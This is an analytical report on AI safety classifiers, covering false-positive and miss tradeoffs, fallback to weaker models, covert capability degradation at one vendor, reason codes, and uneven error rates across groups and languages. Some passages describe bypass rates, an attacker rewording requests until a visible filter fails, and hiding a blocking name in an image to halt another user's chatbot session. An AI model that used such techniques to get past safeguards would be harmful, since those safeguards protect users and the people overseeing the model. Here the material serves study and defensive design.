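Having a weaker model to fall back on changes both costs. A user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 is better off than one who gets a refusal. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a diversion seems to be about a quarter as bad for the user as a refusal. If a refusal would justify a 10% threshold, a diversion would justify about 2.7%.

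But access to a weaker model also reduces the harm from a miss, because the only harm that counts is the extra harm Fable 5's answer makes possible. Diverting a question that Opus 4.8 would answer equally well protects nobody, though the user loses almost nothing. When Fable 5's answer would be much better, diverting the question may prevent serious harm, but a legitimate researcher loses much more. The fallback therefore makes wrong blocks less harmful, but this doesn't show that a wider margin is worthwhile.

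Anthropic accepts this way of measuring harm. Its draft scale for the severity of bypasses uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A bypass that helped someone find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but one that helps someone find it today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, the margin should shrink as competitors' models improve.

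Users can also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they switch to an equally capable model with a looser filter, Anthropic loses customers without preventing any misuse.

The argument about earlier release is stronger, at least when comparing Fable 5 with a broad filter to no Fable 5 at all. Most users got a better model sooner, and those who triggered the filter got the model they would have been using anyway. But the argument doesn't show that the margin had to be so wide, and it weakens with time because the company can keep improving the filter after launch.

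Anthropic narrowed the filter within three months, first for biology and then, with Fable 5.1, for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that part of the 60% reduction in cybersecurity interventions came from a change of policy, under which the new model may look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the classifier improved.

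### A filter tuned the other way

The developers of Bielik Guard, a pair of small filters for Polish text, chose to let more harmful material through in exchange for fewer false positives. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 was too sensitive to text about crime, and that version 1.1 changes only the threshold for that category to correct this.

On 520 toxic prompts, 97% of them about crime, the team found that recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7% for the smaller filter and from 76.2% to 71.4% for the larger one. On 3,000 real user prompts, the new versions had false-positive rates of 0.63% and 0.73%. Wróbel and colleagues argue that too many false positives erode trust and may lead users to switch safety features off. A filter that flags too much could therefore let more harm through.

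The team also published results for version 1.0 of the smaller filter on the same real prompts. The percentages convert to the following counts.

| Version | Prompts flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 |
| 1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 |

The new threshold removed 17 false positives but also lost 8 correct flags. This was an improvement only if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false positive (17/8), though the ratio is imprecise because the counts are small. That weighting may be reasonable for vulgar language, but the change was to the crime category, which includes instructions for making drugs.

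The team labelled only prompts that at least one filter had flagged, so it couldn't measure recall on real traffic. But both versions checked the same prompts, so the smaller filter's recall must have fallen by about 11% of its earlier value (8/74).

Bielik Guard's developers trained it to predict what share of volunteers would put a text in each category, so a score of 0.66 for hate means that about two thirds of them would probably call the text hateful. Someone setting a threshold can't use this score directly as the p in the cost rule, because a text that divides opinion doesn't necessarily have a moderate chance of causing harm.

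### Moving along the curve or getting a better one

Each threshold gives a filter a particular recall and false-positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve, as happened with Bielik Guard. A better filter has a different curve, with higher recall at the same false-positive rate.

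If both kinds of error become rarer, the curve has improved, at least on that test material. If one becomes rarer and the other more common, the filter may only have moved along the same curve. Bielik Guard appears to have a better curve than HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish filter. HerBERT-PL-Guard rightly flagged about 65 of the 3,000 real prompts, almost the same number as Bielik Guard 1.1, but wrongly flagged 141. The comparison isn't exact, because the team judged each filter by that filter's own definition of harm.

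Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also improved in both respects. The 2025 prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version on the same subject refused about 1.74% and stopped more of the attacks collected against the prototype. Sharma and colleagues had adjusted the thresholds, but that alone could hardly have reduced both kinds of error. They had also written a much fuller description of harmless content for the training data and varied the examples more. The new version's advantage may be overstated, however, because the attackers had not designed their attacks for it.

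Another version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that general design with three successors.

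| System | Share of live traffic refused | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Added computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Reading the question and answer together roughly halved both refusals and bypasses, which suggests a better tradeoff between the two. A filter with more context would plausibly make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

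The two-stage systems mainly save money. In the final system, a classifier that needs very little compute reads the main model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. A false positive at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal by itself, so the designers can set the first threshold very low. They can set the second threshold higher, because a mistake at that stage affects the user.

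The final system refuses more traffic than the previous one, so its lower bypass rate could come partly from a stricter setting. It could also be luck, since testers found one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the previous system's rate. It is much clearer that the final system uses far less computation.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original. The 87% comes from a comparison with the 0.38-point rise in refusals from the chemical-weapons version, which was measured on a different sample and in a different way. In the table, the rate falls from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about 32%. The company also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so false positives must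 be slightly rarer.

Training a filter on a specialist subject can also improve its curve. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built BioSafe-Guard to stop requests for toxin designs. They took a language model trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts. On separate test prompts, it refused 98.9% of the toxin requests and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a general filter, refused about 84% of the toxin requests and 11.3% of the harmless ones. Because BioSafe-Guard did better on both, a different threshold can't explain its advantage.

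BioSafe-Guard's scores for harmful and harmless prompts barely overlapped, so people with very different views about how bad each kind of error is could choose different thresholds and still get nearly the same decisions. Scores for real requests are unlikely to separate so neatly. The harmless test set had only 300 prompts, all about proteins, and detection fell to 92.0% on toxin requests reworded to hide their purpose.

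Quan and colleagues also trained an ordinary language model, without the biomedical background, on the same examples. It refused only 0.7% of the harmless protein prompts, slightly fewer than BioSafe-Guard. But when they used it as a filter for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini's score on general biology exam questions fell from 94.0% to 55.5%. With BioSafe-Guard, the score fell only to 93.2%.

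## Choosing what happens when a filter fires

How much harm a false positive does depends partly on what the filter does after it flags something. A wrong flag hardly matters if it only delays an answer by a few seconds, but the user may lose hours if the filter ends the conversation or makes the answer worse without telling them.

### From a warning to a silent change

Apart from masking part of a text, an operator has seven main options.

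| Action | What a wrongly flagged user sees | What they lose | What they can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A notice, with the answer intact | A little time | Ignore it or complain |
| Ask | A question about their purpose, or a choice of how to continue | The time it takes to reply | Reply and carry on |
| Refuse with a reason | A refusal that names the policy area | The whole answer | Reword the request, appeal or use another model |
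| Stop mid-answer | Part of an answer, then an error | The rest of the answer and sometimes the conversation | Retry, often without knowing what to change |
| Erase an answer already shown | Text that disappears | Whatever they hadn't copied | Retry or work from memory |
| Fall back to a weaker model | An answer, ideally with a notice | The difference in quality | Accept it or take the task elsewhere |
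| Degrade silently | An apparently normal answer | Quality, and any time spent relying on it | Nothing, unless they suspect something |

Warnings about a piece of text are mild, as when the secret scanner highlights a possible password, but a warning about the user is more worrying. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a customer of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, describes getting such an email after what they say was ordinary work on web pages. They lost no answers, but they had reason to fear for their account, since OpenAI can follow a warning with restrictions or a ban.

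Stopping and erasing are mostly problems for services that show an answer while the model is still writing it. The output filter may fire after the user has read half the text. Erasing the text then does little to stop a determined attacker, who can record the answer as it arrives, but a legitimate user loses something they were reading. GOV.UK Chat avoids this by finishing its checks before it shows the answer.

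### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people noticed that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT reply "I'm unable to produce a response" or "There was an error generating a response" and end the session, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Users soon found five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names had this effect regardless of context. Ars Technica attributed the stops to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output and found that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's API.

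OpenAI confirmed only part of this, telling The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It removed that block by December 3, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error and that OpenAI would not explain why.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI blocked the names to stop ChatGPT from inventing accusations against real people. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements, and a few months later Ars Technica found that his name stopped the chatbot. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist, as 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* recounts.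 But Turley never sued, and the name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, caused no error. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it chose the names.

Because such a crude filter stops the chatbot from printing a person's name, it blocks every false claim that contains the name, whereas a classifier looking for defamation would miss some. But it also blocks every true statement that names that person or anyone else with the same name. Ars Technica guessed that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer, and pointed out that a teacher with a student of that name couldn't get help sorting a class list. The teacher might not have worked out why, because "There was an error generating a response" looks like a technical fault.

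The hard stop also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's sessions. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint type on an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could have hidden one of the names in a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it. If the filter had masked the name and let the rest of the answer through, neither trick would have had much effect.

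### What fallback costs

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's apps automatically passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but developers using the API got a refusal unless they turned on the fallback or wrote their own.

Testers therefore had to decide how to count flagged items. In the table, the Terminal-Bench score comes from Anthropic, and the others come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Test of Fable 5 | How the tester counted flagged items | Score |
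|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | Used Opus 4.8's answers | 93.18% |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | Counted each refusal as a failure | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (Vals AI) | Used Opus 4.8's answers | 75.14% |
| Vals Index (Vals AI) | Counted each refusal as a failure | 74.92% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Reported diverted tasks separately | 22.8% of its own tasks, 17.6% of diverted tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Let Opus 4.8 finish the task | 84.3% |

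Vals AI ran the tests with the fallback on and then rescored the refusals as failures. The gap between its two GPQA scores implies that the filter flagged at least 37.6% of the questions and Opus 4.8 then answered them correctly. Mythos 5, which is the same model without these filters, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. On science exam questions, the filter therefore lowers the score by about one point with the fallback and almost 39 without it. Someone who looked only at the Vals Index, which covers a much wider range of work, would conclude that the filter made no difference with or without the fallback.

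The fallback does so well on GPQA because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Fable 5 on those questions. The difference is much larger on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming test, where Fable 5 passed 30.2% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%. A programmer whose task of that difficulty goes to Opus 4.8 might be half as likely to succeed. For some kinds of work, the filter removes the benefit of Fable 5 entirely. It flagged every task in ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form.

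Long tasks raise a further problem because the model may change partway through. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials and did not switch back. If Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points worse than Mythos 5 on those trials, as it did on average, the fallback would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points (20.9% of 5.3). Fable 5 actually scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. Perhaps taking over a half-finished task is harder than starting it, or the filter tends to flag tasks that Opus 4.8 is bad at. With about 445 trials per model, the extra loss could also be due to chance.

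Fable 5 also changed models mid-task on Agents' Last Exam, so its 17.6% on diverted tasks may include some of the stronger model's work. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of the tasks it attempted. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that the filter diverted about 35% of tasks, which would make the overall pass rate about 21.0%, but they gave it as 22.0%.

### Codex requests sent to a weaker model

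In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a fallback in Codex that routes some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. A fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judges how risky it is.

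OpenAI tuned this system for recall and acknowledged that it would sometimes block low-risk work. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky prompts with 37.1% precision, and 88.8% of the risky answers with 24.1% precision. So about three quarters of the answers it flagged should have gone through, though the share in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

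OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, the weaker model that took over flagged requests, on the same 11 simulated attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at ten and GPT-5.2 at seven, so rerouting a real attacker would have hindered some attacks, but not most.

The system card disclosed the rerouting, but Codex didn't at first tell users when it happened to them. On February 12, a paying customer noticed that Codex was slower and felt different than it had that morning. They turned on its logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). They later reported that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity. OpenAI planned to add rerouting notices to every version of Codex, according to a response that a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*.

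*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that Codex did show a notice by April. It also collects complaints of wrongful flags from Codex's public bug tracker. They came from someone tidying up their own program's user interface, an entrant in a machine-learning competition, and someone building an interface for a video downloader and using their own browser cookies. Nobody has independently checked these accounts or established how common such flags were, and a software bug may have caused some of the early flags.

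For these users, the switch meant slower responses and a model that was worse at programming. GPT-5.2 was also stricter about security, so someone flagged for legitimate security work could then get a refusal from the fallback model. Repeated flags could send every request from the account to GPT-5.2, regardless of topic.

OpenAI changed the design for GPT-5.6. According to its help page, Codex now tells the user when a request needs an extra safety check and offers to retry it with a faster, weaker model called Luna. A user who waits gets the original model's answer if it passes the check, and otherwise sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promises that this control won't silently switch models. This is better for most wrongly flagged users, who lose a little time but keep the model they chose. However, those whose answers fail the check get nothing from the original model, and too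 many suspicious requests can still trigger checks on everything the account sends.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Fable 5 launched, a safeguard silently degraded answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, reproduces the original passage from the system card. Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. Instead, the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" through methods such as these:

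- Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of the model's weights, or a small set of extra ones. In this case, the purpose would be to make the model less useful for a particular kind of work.

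The safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to the card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully", which is hard to reconcile with a safeguard meant to make some answers less useful. Anthropic also disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, though it found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

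*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the limits would weaken the model's help with the AI side of research into cancer and Alzheimer's.

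Only some of these objections are about secrecy. Howard's would apply equally to an open refusal, and so would most of Neyshabur's.

Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason. It revised the system card on June 11. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 had been quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model and that the documentation hadn't mentioned the restriction. Both claims conflict with the original card, which disclosed the safeguard and ruled out a switch to another model.

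### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic claims that a hidden safeguard makes fewer mistakes because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust. The company's explanation appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

Suppose a filter misses 10% of the possible wordings of a forbidden request. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording, and after 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9^20). To cut that chance to 10%, the filter could miss only about 0.5% of wordings. Lowering its threshold that far would probably flag many more legitimate requests. An attacker who can't see the blocks may accept the first weakened answer instead of rewording the request.

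Hidden limits work only if the attacker can't recognise a weakened answer. A company that builds frontier models could ask Fable 5 for something it already knows how to do, or compare the answer with another model's. The system card had already given it reason to be suspicious. The Codex customer had no warning and still noticed a change of model the same day. A wrongly flagged student or small research team is less likely to check answers this way, so hidden limits may deceive innocent users more reliably than the companies they are meant to slow down.

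Hidden errors go unreported and distort research. Someone comparing models on training code would record the weakened answer as the best Fable 5 could do. By contrast, Vals AI could publish two GPQA scores because it knew which answers had come from Opus 4.8. People who know that a hidden safeguard exists may also distrust answers it never changed. A researcher who gets a poor answer about chip design can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic intervened.

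A hidden safeguard could still do less harm overall if it wrongly flagged few enough people. Suppose a wrongly flagged researcher loses an hour when they know a weaker model has answered, but 16 hours when they unknowingly build on a bad answer. The hidden version would be better for legitimate users only if it wrongly flagged less than a sixteenth as many of them. Anthropic expected the hidden version to make fewer mistakes, and it warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the safeguards. But it published neither version's error rate, so nobody outside the company can say how big the difference was.

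A visible fallback does little harm on many tasks, so a secret one would have to be far more precise to be worthwhile. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly calls the hidden intervention a serious mistake, but defends Anthropic's right to keep others from using the model for frontier development.

### What a reason code changes

A reason code is a short label that a filter returns to show why it acted. The cyber and bio categories in Anthropic's API are examples, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar code, `cyber_policy`.

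The main benefit of a code that identifies a filter's block is that the developer's software can send the request to another model, pass it to a person or tell the user what happened. Without a code, the software may mistake the block for a network fault and send the same request again. That wastes time and, on a system that counts flags, could lead to penalties for the account. Codes also help testers distinguish a filter's blocks from the main model's own refusals.

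The Government Digital Service chose not to show GOV.UK Chat's users which rule an answer had broken. Withholding the rule makes probing harder, but naming a category as broad as "cyber" reveals very little. The explanation is useful mainly to users blocked by mistake, such as a programmer working on a login page, because an attacker who asks for malware already knows why the filter blocked the request.

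However, a broad category doesn't tell that programmer what to change. The Fable 5 user who suspected that the name of a connected data source was setting off the classifier had to work this out alone. Showing users which words triggered the classifier would have helped, but it would also show attackers what to remove.

OpenAI could more easily fix one ambiguity in its notice, which can appear because of either the current request or the account's recent activity. Someone affected by an account-level check could reword a harmless request many times and still get the message. A separate code for account-level checks would let them know to stop rewording, and would reveal almost nothing about how the classifier judges text.

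### One block in an unattended run

A person who is wrongly blocked can usually try something else straight away, but an agent running overnight may make hundreds of requests with nobody there to help. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and the errors are independent, a run of 500 requests has a 39% chance of at least one wrong flag.

If the filter asks a question, the agent may wait until morning for a reply. If it returns an error, the run stops unless the developer has planned for that. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that flags on defensive security work sometimes blocked an agent's goal entirely. An error can also arrive while the model is still writing, so the agent's software must avoid saving half a file or running half a command. If the filter silently weakens a response, the run can finish, but every later step may build on that response.

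Filters that check an agent's actions can block the final step of a task. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that on July 9, 2026, a faulty update to Codex's Guardian check made it treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. An agent could presumably finish its work and then be unable to deliver it. OpenAI rolled the update back within four days.

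Falling back to a weaker model is usually the best choice for an unattended run, ideally for only the flagged step. This is hard to do because agents typically resend the earlier conversation with each request, so the flagged text may set off the filter again. A developer could save the agent's work before each step, let the weaker model complete the flagged one, and leave out the flagged text when the stronger model resumes. Based on the Terminal-Bench figures, this could matter in about a fifth of runs.

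Flags on one agent's activity can also affect other people. If a business doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the model when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business does provide identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

For agents that can take sensitive actions in cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends denying an action when nobody is available to review it. This is sensible for an agent that could delete a database or attack the wrong network, even if it leaves some legitimate jobs unfinished. An agent that only drafts a report could safely continue with a weaker model if it records the change there. In the Agents' Last Exam runs, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so anyone who read only the finished work would have credited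 all of it to Fable 5.

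## Finding out who bears the errors

Suppose 98% of a service's users face a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the other 2%, perhaps toxicologists or speakers of a particular dialect, face a rate of 35%. If everyone sends the same number of legitimate requests, the average rate is 0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 35%, or about 1%. That average makes the filter look good even though the smaller group receives about 70% of the wrong blocks (0.7/0.994) and has about one in three of its legitimate requests blocked.

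### Measuring error rates by group

To find such a group, a tester can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the groups before looking at any results. A group may be the people who write a text, the people it mentions, or everyone who shares a language or an occupation.
2. Collect legitimate material for each group that is as similar as possible in every other respect.
3. Compute each group's false-positive rate, with a confidence interval.
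4. Ask people who know the group's language or work to check a sample of the labels.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show why the test material must be comparable across groups. They tested four language models as hate-speech judges on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

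HateCheck also has 96 harmless sentences that are identical for seven groups except for the group's name. On these, GLM's false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Even this difference could be luck, because the researchers made 28 such comparisons (seven groups for each of four models), and one or two of the 28 intervals would normally exclude zero by chance.

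Both figures are useful. The controlled figure shows that the name of the group explains little of the gap, so an engineer should work on how the filter handles reclaimed slurs. But people who use those words still get the extra blocks, and a tester who reported only the controlled figure would miss those blocks.

Small samples are a common problem. If 13 mistakes amount to a rate of 10.4%, the sample contained about 125 statements, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 6% to 17%. A tester would need about 2,300 harmless items from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%.

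Biased labels can completely hide a difference in false-positive rates between groups. Suppose annotators who don't know a dialect wrongly label 100 of 1,000 harmless posts as hateful, and a filter trained on similar labels flags those 100 and 10 others. The test counts the 100 as correct, so the measured false-positive rate is 10/900, or 1.1%, when the true rate is 110/1,000, or 11%. Annotators can also label hateful posts as harmless. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues reread a sample of apparent false positives from five commercial filters and judged between 2% and 13% of them, depending on the filter, to be hateful.

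### When two kinds of fairness conflict

A filter might be called fair if it has the same false-positive rate for every group, or if it has the same precision for every group, meaning its flags are equally likely to be right. When base rates differ between groups, a filter usually can't meet both standards. Here is an invented filter with the same recall and false-positive rate for two groups, each of which sends 10,000 requests.

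| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged (90% recall) | 900 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged (2% false-positive rate) | 180 | 198 |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |

To raise precision for group B to 83% with the same recall, the operator would have to cut its wrong flags from 198 to 18. That is a false-positive rate of 0.18%, an eleventh of group A's. The general relation comes from rearranging the formula for precision:

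f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision

where f is the false-positive rate, r is recall and b is the base rate. If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the filter makes no wrong flags at all. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in a study of tools that predict reoffending.

The operator could give both groups the same false-positive rate (2%) and precision (31%) by letting recall differ, but the filter would then catch only about 8% of group A's harmful requests.

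The false-positive rate is the better measure of who bears the wrong blocks, because it gives a legitimate user's chance of being blocked. Precision matters more when a flag has further consequences, such as counting towards an account's suspension. About two thirds of the flags against group B are undeserved, compared with one sixth of those against group A. This conflict between the measures is often not visible in test sets. Hartmann and colleagues, for instance, used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for every group, which is sensible for comparing error rates but removes the differences in base rates that exist in live traffic.

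### Identity terms, reclaimed slurs and dialect

*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) summarises early research on uneven errors in hate-speech filters. Teams led by Maarten Sap and Thomas Davidson showed in 2019 that classifiers often mistook African American English for hate speech. Others found that classifiers were also more likely to wrongly flag harmless text if it contained words like "gay", "Muslim" or "Jewish".

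Commercial filters still had the second fault in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, a Google-owned filter for online comments. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection, Google's filter flagged 39.1% of harmless texts overall. But it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of those 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

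The team then changed only the identity word in thousands of sentences. Replacing a word for the majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was much smaller for some groups, and words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than words for white people. OpenAI's filter seemed the least biased.

The likely cause is the training data. In one of the study's own collections, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups as hate speech. A filter trained on such material can score well by treating these words as evidence of hate. Relying on them also makes it miss hateful texts that don't name a group, so the people it wrongly silences may also get less protection.

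Some words that trigger these filters are ordinary names for parts of the body. "Breast" was among the five words that contributed most to Microsoft's false positives on ToxiGen, and "penis" was among the top five for Amazon on another dataset. Neither dataset is about health, so the results don't show how often these filters would block a question about breast cancer. A clinic or sex-education service could find out by running a few hundred of its own questions through them.

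Single examples are weaker evidence than they look. In Hu's comparison of moderation models, two flagged a sentence that described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. One of the two, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of all harmless items, so it would probably also have flagged a harmless sentence on an unrelated topic, such as moving house.

Reclaimed slurs are harder because the same words can be hateful. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested WildGuard on 300 social media posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the hateful ones, so it was in effect detecting the word. It was designed to check requests to chatbots, which may partly explain the result.

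Most of the other systems did somewhat better, but none agreed closely with the community's judgements. Agreement was worst for the slur against Black people, where it was at or below chance for nearly every system. The test is severe because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a filter given only the text doesn't have that information.

Telling a filter about reclaimed language helped in one case, but probably also let some hateful posts through. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed slurs are allowed, its F1 score for recognising them rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones.

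Filters also wrongly flag statements by people who quote abuse to oppose it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, another model that Wang and Song tested, flagged 27 of 173 such statements (16%), and these 27 were spread evenly across the groups.

A filter can miss more hate speech against some groups than against others. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. It allowed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people. Giving it a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex only reduced the gap to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and harmless items) didn't reveal the gap, as it was above 95% for all four models.

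There is less evidence on how current filters treat dialect. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of the false positives that Hartmann and colleagues sampled, but this does not measure how often filters wrongly flag people who write in dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) studied refusals by a main model rather than a separate filter. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused the same prompts at different rates depending on the race the user stated, and refused far less often when only dialect suggested the user's race. This suggests that dialect does not always lead to more refusals. The study used 706 prompts on which the model's behaviour varied, so the differences would be smaller across ordinary requests.

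### Languages other than English

A filter trained mostly on English may treat an unfamiliar script as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data built to prevent this. On a public test with about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages, the paper's smaller filter had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, or 3.2% after correction for faulty labels. The correction reduced the miss rate much more, from 9.5% to 3.1%, because the test had labelled many harmless items as harmful. Such corrections are often justified, but developers have an interest in finding that their own filter was right.

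An average over languages can mislead in the same way as an average over users. With equal numbers of items in each of 17 languages, an average rate of 4.3% could mean 4.3% in every language, or 3% in 16 of them and 25% in the other. Speakers of that last language would find the filter almost unusable.

Misses may be the more common problem outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human judgements of models' answers, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. The tests covered whole systems, so they don't show whether the filters or the main models were at fault.

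Individual reports are hard to interpret. *Whose Safety?* (Isackson, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini refused to answer a question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris, then answered a similar one in English. Gemini attributed the refusal to its safety filters, but a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is poor evidence, and the two questions weren't identical. A better test would be to send exact translations of several hundred harmless questions, several times each.

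### Security researchers, biologists and students

When a filter targets a subject, the people who work on that subject get most of its false positives. Security practitioners complained about Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch. One told SecurityBrief US that ordinary defensive terms, such as "CVE" (the label for an entry in the public list of known software flaws), often sent requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The practitioner contrasted this with a "5% false-positive rate" reported by Anthropic, but that figure was the share of sessions with any flag, so the rate among security staff could be much higher.

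The complaint gives no counts, so it doesn't show how much higher the rate was. The filter blocked none of the computer security exam questions in the 120-question probe, but the complaint suggests that those questions were a poor substitute for a security team's daily work.

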